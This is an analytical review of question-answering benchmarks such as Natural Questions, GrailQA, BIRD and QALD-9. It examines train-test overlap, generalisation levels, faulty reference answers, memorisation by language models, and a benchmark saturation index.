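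Fusion-in-Decoder scores 23 points lower on new questions with familiar answers than on repeated questions. Rare answers are a less convincing explanation for this drop, because all the answers in both groups occur in the training set. But the repeated questions may be ones that many people ask, and these may be easier to answer from Wikipedia because popular subjects have better articles. Lewis and colleagues did not retrain the systems without the duplicates, which would have isolated the effect of repetition.

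An easier check is to include a method that does not train on the data. *DOGR* (2025) uses a version of Natural Questions in which systems have to find the right document, and splits the test questions into 6,075 whose document also occurs in the training data and 1,755 whose document doesn't. DPR ranked the right document first for 50.2% of the first group and 50.0% of the second. BM25, a keyword formula that needs no training, scored 29.1% and 32.3%, so the questions about new documents were slightly easier. DPR therefore probably gained a little from familiar documents, but the easier questions in the second group hid this and made its results look like perfect generalisation.

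### New combinations and new entities

Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, looked more closely at what makes new questions hard. They used language-processing software to break each question into a question word, a verb, any entities with a Wikipedia page, and other details such as "main character". Following Keysers and colleagues, they call these parts atoms. They then sorted the test questions into three categories:

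- **Overlap:** a single training question contains all the atoms.
- **Compositional:** every atom occurs somewhere in the training set, but no single training question contains them all.
- **Novel-entity:** the question names an entity that occurs in no training question.

Four expert annotators checked the results. For example, they decided that "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain" was not compositional, because the training set has a question about "the rate of corporation tax in uk". In the Natural Questions test set, 837 questions were in the overlap category, 1,105 in the compositional category and 597 in the novel-entity category. The other 30% did not fit any category clearly enough.

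The table gives exact match on Natural Questions for the six systems they tested.

| System | Overall | Overlap | Compositional | Novel-entity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RePAQ | 47.3 | 78.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 26.5 | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

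Fusion-in-Decoder did best on both kinds of new question. On Natural Questions, it scored 13.1 points below its overall result on compositional questions and 5.4 points below on novel-entity questions. On TriviaQA, the gaps were 9.6 and 1.5 points. These gaps understate the problem because the overall score includes the new questions. On Natural Questions, the system scored 39 points lower on compositional questions and 31 points lower on novel-entity questions than it did on overlap questions.

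RePAQ shows that copying answers can work better with a larger collection of questions. It returns the answer to the most similar question among 65 million automatically generated question-answer pairs, and it beat both RAG and DPR overall.

Unfamiliar names were the main difficulty for the two closed-book models, since a model can't recall facts about an entity it has learned little about. They seem to matter less for open-book systems, which can retrieve passages about the entity. Liu and colleagues took 100 novel-entity questions and replaced the new name with one from the training set, in both the question and the retrieved passages. Fusion-in-Decoder gave the same answer to 73 of them, and some of the other changes were due to faulty replacements.

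Compositional questions were harder for these systems partly because the passages they found did not cover the whole question. For "Who played Mary in Christmas with the Kranks?", no passage mentioned both Mary and the film, and Fusion-in-Decoder named another actress from the cast. Questions about very common entities such as the United States caused a different problem. When asked how many farmers the country has, the system gave the number of farms, which it had found in the same Wikipedia article.

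Better search would close only part of the gap. When the researchers gave Fusion-in-Decoder one passage containing the answer and filled the rest with random passages, its score on compositional questions rose from 40.0 to 46.1, but its score on overlap questions was still 74.3.

### How these categories differ from the three levels

Liu and colleagues note that Gu and colleagues had defined similar levels for knowledge bases, but the resemblance is partly misleading because entities count as atoms in Liu and colleagues' categories but not as schema items in the three levels. The first two examples below come from Liu and colleagues, and the others continue the earlier film examples.

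| Test question | What the training set contains | Category for text | Level for knowledge bases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics? | the same question with "won" | overlap | i.i.d. |
| When is the next *Scandal* episode coming out? | the same question about *Fairy Tail*, and another question about *Scandal* | compositional | i.i.d. |
| Who directed *Alien*? | the same question about *Jaws*, but nothing about *Alien* | novel-entity | i.i.d. |
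| Where was the director of *Alien* born? | all the parts, in separate questions | compositional | compositional |
| Who composed the music for *Alien*? | questions about *Alien*, but none about composers | none | zero-shot |

A question that only swaps one television series for another is compositional in Liu and colleagues' study and i.i.d. in GrailQA. Their compositional scores therefore measure a different ability from GrailQA's. Their study also has no good counterpart to GrailQA's zero-shot level. Liu and colleagues sorted questions with a new verb or other new details only if the questions also named a new entity, so the 30% they left unsorted probably includes many questions about unfamiliar relations.

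The i.i.d. level can hide large differences in scores because it doesn't account for wording or entities. Fusion-in-Decoder's scores on overlap and novel-entity questions differ by 31 points, although many questions in both categories would count as i.i.d. over a knowledge base. Gu and colleagues describe WebQuestions as i.i.d., as do Jiang and Usbeck, and more than a quarter of its test questions are outright repeats.

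### Do current systems have the same problem?

The systems in these two studies are much weaker than today's, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the studies with current models, scoring repeated and new questions separately. The information needed to do this is often missing. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that the developers of only nine of 30 models had published either their training data or figures on its overlap with test sets.

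The datasets are still used, for example to train and test search agents, which are language models that learn to run several searches before they answer. According to a comparison in *ReSeek* (2025), the agent DeepResearcher was trained on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and two other datasets, and tested on questions from those four and three more.

*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the 51,713 test questions in seven benchmarks overlapped with the training data of another agent, Search-R1. It counted a test question as similar if a training question had the same answer and the two questions shared at least 60% of their combined vocabulary. Only 1,108 test questions, or 2.1%, met this condition, and 14 were identical to a training question.

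This does not mean that repetition has fallen from about 30% to 2%. Search-R1's training data include Natural Questions, but that dataset supplies only 7% of the pooled test questions. If a third of its test questions were repeats and no other benchmark had any, the pooled share would be only about 2.3%. Matching words also misses many paraphrases. Lewis and colleagues' annotators paired "who does april end up with on parks and rec" with "who does april marry in parks and rec". They share six of twelve distinct words, or 50%, so Qian and colleagues' method would not count them as a repeat.

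The paper's own agent, Dr. Free, learns from questions it generates from Wikidata facts and Wikipedia passages. Only 25 test questions resembled its training questions, and only four of those asked for the same fact. It still outperformed a supervised baseline, so a current agent can do well on these benchmarks even when almost none of the test questions repeat its training questions.

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) comes closest to repeating the analysis by subset, but it looks for answers in a model's training text, not for repeated questions. The study used nanochat, a family of small language models with public pre-training data. A search of 97 million web documents found text that answers 66.2% of the test questions in Natural Questions. Without access to documents, models with about two billion parameters answered 20% to 25% of these questions correctly. One of the models answered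 only 0.8% of the rest correctly.

This gap is not evidence of leakage, because learning a fact from the web and later recalling it is a legitimate way to answer a question. But a difference remained even when the models received a passage containing the answer. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the larger models scored 10 to 13 points higher on exact match if the answer was in their pre-training data. The difference was 4 to 6 points when another language model graded the answers more leniently. As in the older studies, some of the difference may arise because facts missing from 97 million documents tend to be obscure.

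Some benchmark makers now avoid the most heavily used datasets. According to *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025), the second version of MTEB, a collection of tests for search models, leaves out Natural Questions and the search dataset MS MARCO because developers often train on them. Others write new questions, as in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025), which introduced a test of 148 queries about events after April 2025. This test is about as small as QALD-9, and its questions are new only to models whose training data end before those events.

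## How do wrong reference answers affect the measurement?

The scores in the preceding sections are meaningful only if the reference answers are right. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 question–answer pairs from 16 knowledge-base datasets and judged only 57% correct on average. For GrailQA, they judged 30% correct, although some systems agree with its reference answers almost 90% of the time.

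### An audit of 16 datasets

Two annotators with experience in the field reviewed each pair independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the answer was correct, whether the question was clear and whether the query, if there was one, matched the question. The samples from WebQuestionsSP and ComplexWebQuestions were larger because most recent papers use one or both. The table shows ten of the results, with Wilson intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

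| Dataset | Questions checked | Judged correct | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FreeBaseQA (trivia) | 60 | 98.7% | 91–100% |
| CFQ | 60 | 71.7% | 59–81% |
| GraphQuestions | 60 | 70.0% | 57–80% |
| KQA Pro | 60 | 66.7% | 54–77% |
| QALD-9 | 60 | 61.7% | 49–73% |
| WebQuestionsSP | 100 | 52.0% | 42–62% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.3% | 44–55% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | 60 | 38.3% | 27–51% |
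| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% | 20–43% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% | 12–32% |

The other datasets range from 43% to 65%. The samples are large enough to distinguish FreeBaseQA from the rest, but too small to show which of the bottom three is worst. The published figures also have small inconsistencies. For example, 98.67% of 60 questions is not a whole number, MetaQA's figure is 20% in the table but 25% in the text, and the table's rows average 56%, not 57%.

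Most of the faults are of four kinds:

| Fault | Question | Reference answer | Objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? | 1984 | He made his debut in 1984 and returned in 1995. |
| Outdated | Who is the president of Peru now? | Ollanta Humala | He left office in 2016. |
| Incomplete | What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene? | *Darwinius masillae* | There are many others. |
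| Ambiguous | Which automotive designer designed NA? | Koichi Hayashi, Tom Matano, Bob Hall | "NA" could mean several things. |

The first two questions come from WebQuestionsSP and the last two from GrailQA. The faults affect scores in different ways, but the published percentages do not show how common each one is.

### Why 5.6% and 70% can both be right

Gu and colleagues had reported an error rate of 5.6% for GrailQA. Zhang and colleagues, who were checking different things, rejected 70% of their sample from the same benchmark.

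Gu and colleagues compared 100 queries (logical forms) with the questions students had written for them. Three of the questions meant something else, mostly because the student had misread the direction of a relation. Of 576 rewordings by crowd workers, 12 did not match the student's question. This check did not test whether the answers are true. The answers come from running the queries on a fixed copy of Freebase, which is no longer updated.

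Whether a reference answer counts as wrong depends on the criterion. If Freebase lists only one Eocene fossil, a query for all Eocene fossils will return only that one. The item passes Gu and colleagues' check because the query matches the question, but it fails Zhang and colleagues' check because far more Eocene fossils exist. Zhang and colleagues also rejected a MetaQA answer partly because it omits a film from 2023, although MetaQA dates from 2018. Whether a question is ambiguous also depends on the criterion. Few readers would guess that "NA" is the code for the first Mazda MX-5, but a system that receives the correct entity with the question doesn't need to guess.

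High scores on GrailQA support this explanation. The system in *GAPD*, which receives the correct entities, returned exactly the reference answers for 87.8% of the validation questions. If 30% of those questions have answers the auditors would accept, and the system matched all of them, it must also have matched about 83% of the answers they would reject, since (0.878 − 0.30)/0.70 ≈ 0.83. No system could reproduce that many random slips, but this one can easily reproduce gaps and outdated facts because its queries run on the same Freebase as the reference queries.

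Systems also do well when they are scored on matching the reference query itself, a score that gaps in Freebase can't raise. In *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering*, a parser based on Llama 3.1 8B matched 90.6% of the reference queries for i.i.d. questions, even though it had to find the entities itself. It matched 78.5% across the whole validation set.

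KQA Pro, a benchmark of complex questions, shows the same contrast. The auditors rejected a third of their sample, yet the parser in *GraphQ IR* (2022) failed on only 979 test questions, about 8%. The researchers examined 100 of these failures and attributed 28 to inaccurate annotation. If the same share holds for all 979, inaccurate annotation accounts for about 270 failures, or 2.3% of the test set. This estimate excludes any faulty questions on which the parser matched the reference.

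Some of the auditors' objections are doubtful. They rejected a clumsy GrailQA question about a time zone 12.75 hours ahead of UTC partly because they considered the offset non-standard, but the Chatham Islands in New Zealand use it. Other answers they rejected are clearly wrong. One question asks which championship the 1912–13 Scottish Cup season belongs to, and the reference answer is the 1913 Scottish Cup Final.

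Gu and colleagues' 5.6% is the better estimate of how many references are unfair to a parser that queries the same copy of Freebase. It is still imprecise, since three mismatches in 100 logical forms are compatible with a true rate of 1% to 8%. The audit is more relevant for a system that answers from the web or from memory. When asked about Peru's president, a parser can return Humala and be marked correct, while a system with current information is marked wrong. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in InfoSeek, a benchmark of questions about images. InfoSeek's reference answers come from Wikidata but systems search Wikipedia, so a system can retrieve and reason perfectly and still be marked wrong.

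### How errors change scores and gaps

Let e be the share of questions with a faulty reference, a the system's accuracy on the other questions, and c the share of faulty references that its output happens to match. Its score is then

S = (1 − e)a + ec.

A system that is always right has a = 1 and c = 0, so its score is 1 − e. If e is 5.6%, as in GrailQA, the score is 94.4%. A system can exceed this only by making the same mistakes as the annotators. Wrong reference answers also shrink measured improvements. If e is 10% and c stays the same, a 5-point gain on the sound questions raises the score by only 4.5 points.

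In practice c is often well above zero. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 245 faulty items in the development set of Spider, the text-to-SQL benchmark. Its system had received credit for 62 of them (25%), and its accuracy on the remaining questions was 96.5%.

Errors can also create a gap between levels of generalisation where none exists. Suppose a system gets 80% of the soundly annotated questions right at both the i.i.d. and the zero-shot level:

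| Situation | Faulty i.i.d. references | Faulty zero-shot references | I.i.d. score | Zero-shot score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors spread evenly, none matched | 10% | 10% | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Errors mostly in zero-shot questions, none matched | 2% | 18% | 78.4 | 65.6 |
| Errors spread evenly, 80% of the i.i.d. ones matched | 10% | 10% | 80.0 | 72.0 |

In the second row, uneven errors produce a gap of almost 13 points. Errors skewed in the other direction could hide a real gap of the same size.

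The case in the third row is a particular risk for benchmarks that produce many questions from one query pattern. A mistake in the pattern can appear in both the training and test sets, so a trained system can learn it and get credit for reproducing it on i.i.d. questions. The system has no such advantage on zero-shot questions, where the annotators' mistakes involve relations it has never seen.

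There is some evidence that errors cluster by question type. *TIARA* (2022) describes a check of 50 GrailQA questions on which its parser was marked wrong. The parser's output was correct for three of them (6%). These were mainly comparisons in which the question has "larger than" but the reference query has "at least", although only about 5% of GrailQA's questions involve comparisons. This mismatch always affects exact match on queries, but it changes the answers only if something has exactly the stated value. BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, has similar problems. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) corrects a question about "at least 200 movies" whose hint was "> 200".

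Neither audit of GrailQA gives separate error rates for i.i.d., compositional and zero-shot questions, so it is unclear whether errors distort the comparison between these three levels. Checking 300 questions at each level would measure an error rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points.

Comparisons between datasets have the same problem. *MCTS-KBQA* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 of its system's errors on each of three datasets. On ComplexWebQuestions, the researchers judged 34 of the 100 to be valid alternatives to the reference query, compared with two on GrailQA. For example, the reference query for the Buddha's country uses "nationality", but the system used "place of birth". The reference query itself was wrong in five cases on ComplexWebQuestions and ten on GrailQA. A lower score on ComplexWebQuestions is therefore partly due to accepting only one reading of each question.

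Scoring can also penalise a right answer because of its wording. A WebQuestionsSP question about the name of the Australian dollar has "AUD" as its reference answer, so "Australian dollar" fails an exact match. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether answers that failed exact match meant the same as the reference. On their own benchmark, this raised the accuracy of PoG, which uses GPT-4o to explore a knowledge base, from 50.7% to 60.2%. The problem mainly affects systems that write their answers in words, since a parser's query returns the knowledge base's own entity.

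### How corrections changed a text-to-SQL ranking

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much annotation errors affect system rankings. It audits BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, and Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider with much longer queries.

An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model tested each reference query by running its own queries on the database, then reported any faults. Two researchers independently checked every example it flagged, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The researchers then looked for similar faults in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they added errors that an earlier human audit had found.

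The researchers found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions (62.8%). They confirmed 83% of the agent's flags on BIRD and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow. The agent had missed 23 of the 161 errors from the earlier audit, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

In both benchmarks, about 58% of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the database. For example, some BIRD queries about an event's budget don't add up its several entries. Other faulty examples reflect mistakes in general knowledge, such as reading "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten. These mistakes are in the reference queries themselves, unlike gaps in Freebase, so a parser can lose points for writing the correct query.

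To measure the effect on rankings, the team drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 systems on both versions. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. The original leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Systems moved five places on average.

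The rank correlation between systems' results on the original and corrected versions was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With 16 systems, this is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7. The ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so an unusual sample is unlikely to explain the change in ranking.

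The changes for individual systems are less certain, because each question is worth a full point. CHESS gained 26 questions and lost seven, which is very unlikely to be chance. SFT CodeS-15B, which fell the most, gained nine and lost 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

For 12 of the questions CHESS gained, the team had corrected only the reference query. In 11 of these cases, the query CHESS wrote for the original version already matched the corrected reference. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, lost two questions on which it had made the same mistake as the annotators, counting duplicates that it should have ignored. Two cases are too few to show that it learned the mistake from BIRD's training data, but they fit the prediction in the third row of the earlier table.

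Some of the change comes from clearer instructions rather than fairer scoring, because the team also reworded 19 questions and corrected the hints for 17. When human annotators corrected only the queries, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected version.

### Generating questions with checked answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy for knowledge-base benchmarks called KGQAGen. It generates questions from Wikidata in four steps:

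1. A program picks an entity from a Wikipedia list of important topics and collects facts that connect it to about 15 others.
2. GPT-4.1 decides whether these facts support a clear question that needs at least two steps. If they don't, it chooses entities to explore further, and the program adds more facts.
3. Once there are enough facts, GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answer and a SPARQL query, and lists the facts that support the answer.
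4. The program runs the query on Wikidata and compares the result with the answer. If they differ, GPT-4o-mini can revise the query up to three times. The program discards the question if they still differ.

About 30% of the 15,451 generated questions failed the last step, and the remaining 10,787 form the benchmark KGQAGen-10k. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of these and judged 289 correct (96.3%, with an interval of 94% to 98%). That is a far higher share than they found in most older datasets, but they were judging their own benchmark. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), another benchmark generated with a language model, human checkers found errors in about 20–25% of the questions and traced 35% of those errors to outdated or incorrect data.

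The check in step 4 can't show that the question and the query mean the same thing, because one model wrote both. One faulty question asks for an architect of Costa Rica's national stadium who also won several general elections, but its reference answer is a politician who was not an architect.

The check also seems to have been looser than the main description suggests. In their analysis of the 11 faulty questions, Zhang and colleagues write that it accepted any overlap between the query's results and the proposed answer. This would explain why a question about the leader of the Revolt of the Three Feudatories in seventeenth-century China has four wrong answers, including the Qing dynasty, alongside the correct one, Wu Sangui. Requiring the results and the proposed answer to match exactly would catch some of these errors. Rerunning the queries on newer versions of Wikidata can keep the answers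 up to date, though it can't add facts that Wikidata lacks.

More accurate answers do not make a benchmark a better test of generalisation. KGQAGen-10k has 8,629 training questions and 1,079 test questions, but Zhang and colleagues do not sort the test questions by level or describe holding out any relations or query patterns. Since every question has a query, other researchers could count the questions at each level or split the dataset differently. The wording would still be narrow, because one language model wrote all the questions and about a third are longer than 30 words, far longer than the search questions in WebQuestionsSP.

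*UltRAG* (2026) excludes WebQuestionsSP and ComplexWebQuestions because of the audit and tests its system on KGQAGen-10k and GTSQA instead. GTSQA partly makes up for what KGQAGen-10k lacks, since many GTSQA test questions involve unseen relations.

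## What do these benchmarks show about large language models?

The i.i.d., compositional and zero-shot levels compare a test question with a known training set. But a large language model is also pretrained on an enormous amount of text. A question is new to the model only if it uses a schema item that appears in neither the training set nor the pretraining text. Most developers don't publish the pretraining text, so outsiders usually can't check this.

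GrailQA's training set leaves out American football, but the pretraining text of any current language model mentions the sport many times. Freebase also gives its relations readable English names, such as `people.person.place_of_birth`. A zero-shot question may therefore test only whether a language model can match familiar words to a relation name it has not been trained to use.

A model may also know the answer already. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o questions from the trivia benchmark FreeBaseQA without access to a knowledge base, and it got 90.39% of them right by exact match. This score appears to come from the full test set, where it matches 3,612 right answers out of 3,996. No number of right answers out of the 60 questions in their audit of reference answers would give that percentage. A high score on FreeBaseQA is therefore weak evidence that a system can use a knowledge base.

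A model that has memorised a benchmark's own questions and queries is a case of leakage, because its score no longer predicts how it will do on other questions. Knowing the names and codes that a knowledge base uses is not leakage, and neither is recalling facts from the web.

### What models know about Wikidata

In *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025) asked language models to match names with Wikidata codes. GPT-4o, which they call GPT-4, correctly matched 107 of the 200 most common entities and 81 of the 100 most common relations. Llama 3 70B matched 45 of these entities and 38 of the relations. On a random sample of 1,000 entities, Llama 3 70B matched only 24, all from the half that appears more often in Wikidata.

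A common relation that is missing from a benchmark's training set may therefore still have appeared in GPT-4o's training data, while a rare one is less likely to have done so. This counts in favour of Jiang and Usbeck's re-splitting method, whose zero-shot questions mostly involve rare relations.

Ranaldi and colleagues then had the models write queries for QALD-9 questions in three conditions. In the first, the prompt listed every code the query needed, along with its name. In the second, it listed only the codes, and in the third, it gave neither. The table shows F1 on the Wikidata version.

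| Model | Codes and names | Codes only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 58.0 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.3 | 47.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.9 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 20.7 | 3.7 |

Removing the names lowered GPT-4o's score by less than five points. Ranaldi and colleagues attribute this small drop to the model's knowledge of the codes. But Wikidata's codes start with Q for entities and P for relations, so if a question needs one of each, a model can put them in the right places without knowing what they mean. The researchers examined 50 correct GPT-4o queries in this condition, and nine involved codes that the model had failed to recognise in the matching test.

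All four models did badly when they were given no codes. Their low scores mostly reflect poor recall of arbitrary numbers, which a system doesn't need to memorise if it can look the codes up.

### Have models memorised the benchmarks?

In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorisation from skill at writing queries. They tested 11 open models on QALD-9-plus, an extended version of the popular QALD-9, and on the rarely used Wikidata version of CFQ. Some prompts gave the Wikidata codes and names that the query needed. Others replaced the codes with invented ones, such as `kg:1548` for "developer", and did not mention Wikidata.

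With the real codes, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote correct queries for 257 of 460 QALD-9-plus questions (56%), but for only 24 of 155 questions from the rarely used CFQ-based benchmark (15%). Gashkov and colleagues conclude that the models did better on QALD-9-plus because they had memorised more of it. To check whether clumsy wording could explain the difference instead, they reworded 140 of the CFQ-based questions, but the best model still got only 14% right.

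This rules out wording as the explanation, but not difficulty, since the CFQ-based questions often have many more conditions. The results with invented codes are also evidence against memorisation. If memorisation had raised the scores on QALD-9-plus, hiding the real codes should have caused a larger proportional drop there. But Qwen's correct queries fell from 257 to 229 on QALD-9-plus and from 24 to 2 on the CFQ-based benchmark. Perhaps complicated queries depend more on knowing how Wikidata arranges its facts, and the models couldn't use that knowledge when the prompt didn't identify the knowledge base.

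The models sometimes wrote real Wikidata codes even though the prompt contained only invented ones. On QALD-9-plus, the rate of this error was 32% for Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral-Large and Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 2% to 5% on the rarely used benchmark. The models must have recalled these codes from pre-training, but they could have learned them from Wikidata itself without seeing the QALD questions.

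A new benchmark built like the old one would be a better test. Gashkov and colleagues mention that SPARQLGEN, a prompted system, did very well on QALD-9 but poorly on the newer QALD-10. Memorisation could explain the gap, but so could QALD-10's move from DBpedia's readable identifiers to Wikidata's opaque codes. An earlier text-to-SQL study rebuilt Spider with new databases that had the same structure but were not on the web, and GPT models did worse on them. Ranaldi and colleagues consider this infeasible for large knowledge bases, because nobody can write a second set of real-world facts.

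None of this evidence concerns GrailQA. Its test set is hidden, but its validation questions and queries are public, and most recent papers report validation results.

### Has the gap between the levels closed?

The table shows F1 on GrailQA's validation set, as reported in *GAPD* and *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering*, whose method is called SALR. RNG-KBQA is an older system included for comparison.

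| System | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Fine-tuned** | | | |
| RNG-KBQA (2022) | 89.0 | 68.9 | 74.7 |
| KBQA-o1 (2025) | 85.5 | 77.6 | 76.1 |
| KnowCoder-A1 (2025) | 81.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 |
| KBQA-R1 (2025) | 91.5 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| TIARA with SALR (2026) | 92.8 | 80.9 | 84.1 |
| GAPD (2026) | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
| **Prompted (2026)** | | | |
| GLM-5 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 75.5 |
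| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.1 | 65.7 | 78.0 |
| gpt-5.3-codex | 64.3 | 65.6 | 79.6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |

The gap in scores between i.i.d. questions and unfamiliar ones has narrowed. RNG-KBQA scored 20 points lower on compositional questions than on i.i.d. ones and 14 points lower on zero-shot ones. For GAPD, the best fine-tuned system, the differences are 7 and 5 points. GAPD still falls 13 F1 points short of a perfect score on compositional questions and 11 on zero-shot ones, about twice its 6-point shortfall on i.i.d. questions. The zero-shot score is based on only five domains.

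GAPD uses reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to explore the knowledge base step by step. Normally the reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't show which step of a failed attempt went wrong. GAPD compares the entities the model has reached with those the reference query reaches, and uses the match to find the correct next step. It then checks how the model's word probabilities would change if the prompt revealed that step, and rewards the words that would become more likely. GAPD beat KBQA-R1, which learns from the final answer alone, by 4.5 points on compositional questions, 3.5 on zero-shot questions and 2.3 on i.i.d. questions.

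All four prompted models did better on zero-shot questions than on i.i.d. ones, as did TARGA, which does not use GrailQA's training set. The prompted models were not fine-tuned on that set either, so their scores roughly measure how hard each group of questions is without GrailQA training.

By that measure, the gap has closed less than it seems. The prompted models average 66 on both i.i.d. and compositional questions, and 79 on zero-shot questions. GAPD beats these averages by 28, 21 and 10 points respectively. Its training helped most with questions that resemble the training data, but its scores at the three levels look nearly equal because the zero-shot questions are easier.

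This comparison is imprecise because the researchers tested the prompted models on only 200 GrailQA questions to save money. Three of the models' exact-match percentages are consistent with a split of 50 i.i.d., 35 compositional and 115 zero-shot questions. GAPD's lead on i.i.d. questions differs from its lead on zero-shot questions by about 18 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The prompted models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

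A larger language model does not seem to help more with zero-shot questions than with other kinds. When the TIARA system's original T5-large was replaced with Llama 3.1 8B, which has about ten times as many parameters, F1 rose by 2.0 points on i.i.d. questions, 3.2 on compositional questions and 2.0 on zero-shot questions. If the larger model helped mainly through familiarity with Freebase from pre-training, F1 should have risen most on zero-shot questions. However, the two versions' scores come from different papers, and TIARA's retriever may limit both versions by failing to find the right relations.

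A change that lowers scores on i.i.d. questions in one benchmark may raise them in another. SALR is a method that lets a model work through several steps in its internal representations before it writes a query. When researchers added it to another system, SG-KBQA, F1 fell by 2.7 points on GrailQA's i.i.d. questions but rose by 1.1 points on WebQuestionsSP, which they describe as mainly i.i.d.

### Do retrieved examples help mainly with i.i.d. questions?

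A prompted system can still use a benchmark's training set by searching it for similar questions and including them in the prompt as examples. The two 2026 papers report very different results for the same three prompted systems. The table shows the F1 scores from GAPD, followed by those from the SALR paper.

| System | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KB-BINDER | 43.3 → 77.4 | 36.6 → 58.3 | 44.0 → 49.9 |
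| KB-Coder | 45.5 → 81.0 | 38.6 → 57.8 | 47.3 → 54.1 |
| ARG-KBQA | 51.5 → 81.5 | 41.8 → 55.8 | 52.1 → 61.4 |

Neither paper explains the difference. The higher scores probably come from versions that retrieve similar training questions, and the lower ones from versions that use the same few examples every time. If so, retrieval adds an average of 33 points on i.i.d. questions, 18 on compositional questions and 7 on zero-shot ones. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in text-to-SQL, where examples helped less when they were less similar to the test questions.

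KB-Coder, which is prompted without fine-tuning, does slightly better on zero-shot than on i.i.d. questions in one paper and 27 points worse in another. Knowing that a system is prompted without fine-tuning is therefore not enough to tell whether it depends on the training data.

### When the best models tie

Some benchmarks stop being useful because the best models all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and measured it for 60 text benchmarks. Let s₁ be the best model's score, s₅ the fifth-best and n the number of test questions. Their index is

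S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

and SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α).

This is the standard error of a difference between two separate tests, except that it replaces n with n^α. The researchers set α to 0.5, so they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. An index near 1 means the top five models' scores are very close together relative to this error, and an index near 0 means they are far apart. The researchers call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7, meaning a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. By this rule, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

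Akhtar and colleagues found that larger test sets were less saturated, and they recommend larger tests partly for this reason. But part of this link is built into the formula. Suppose that the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on tests of different sizes:

| Test questions | Index with α = 0.5 | Index with α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
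| 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

The models' scores are the same in every row, but the index falls as the test grows. That is reasonable for a measure of whether a test can separate models, but it isn't independent evidence that larger tests stay useful for longer. Comparing test size with the raw gap between scores would avoid this problem.

The number of saturated benchmarks also depends heavily on α. With α = 0, which ignores test size, even a gap between scores of 90% and 80% gives an index of 0.96, so almost every benchmark would count as saturated. When the index is split into five bands, changing α from 0.5 to 0 left only 23% of benchmarks in the same band, and changing it to 1 left 18%. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

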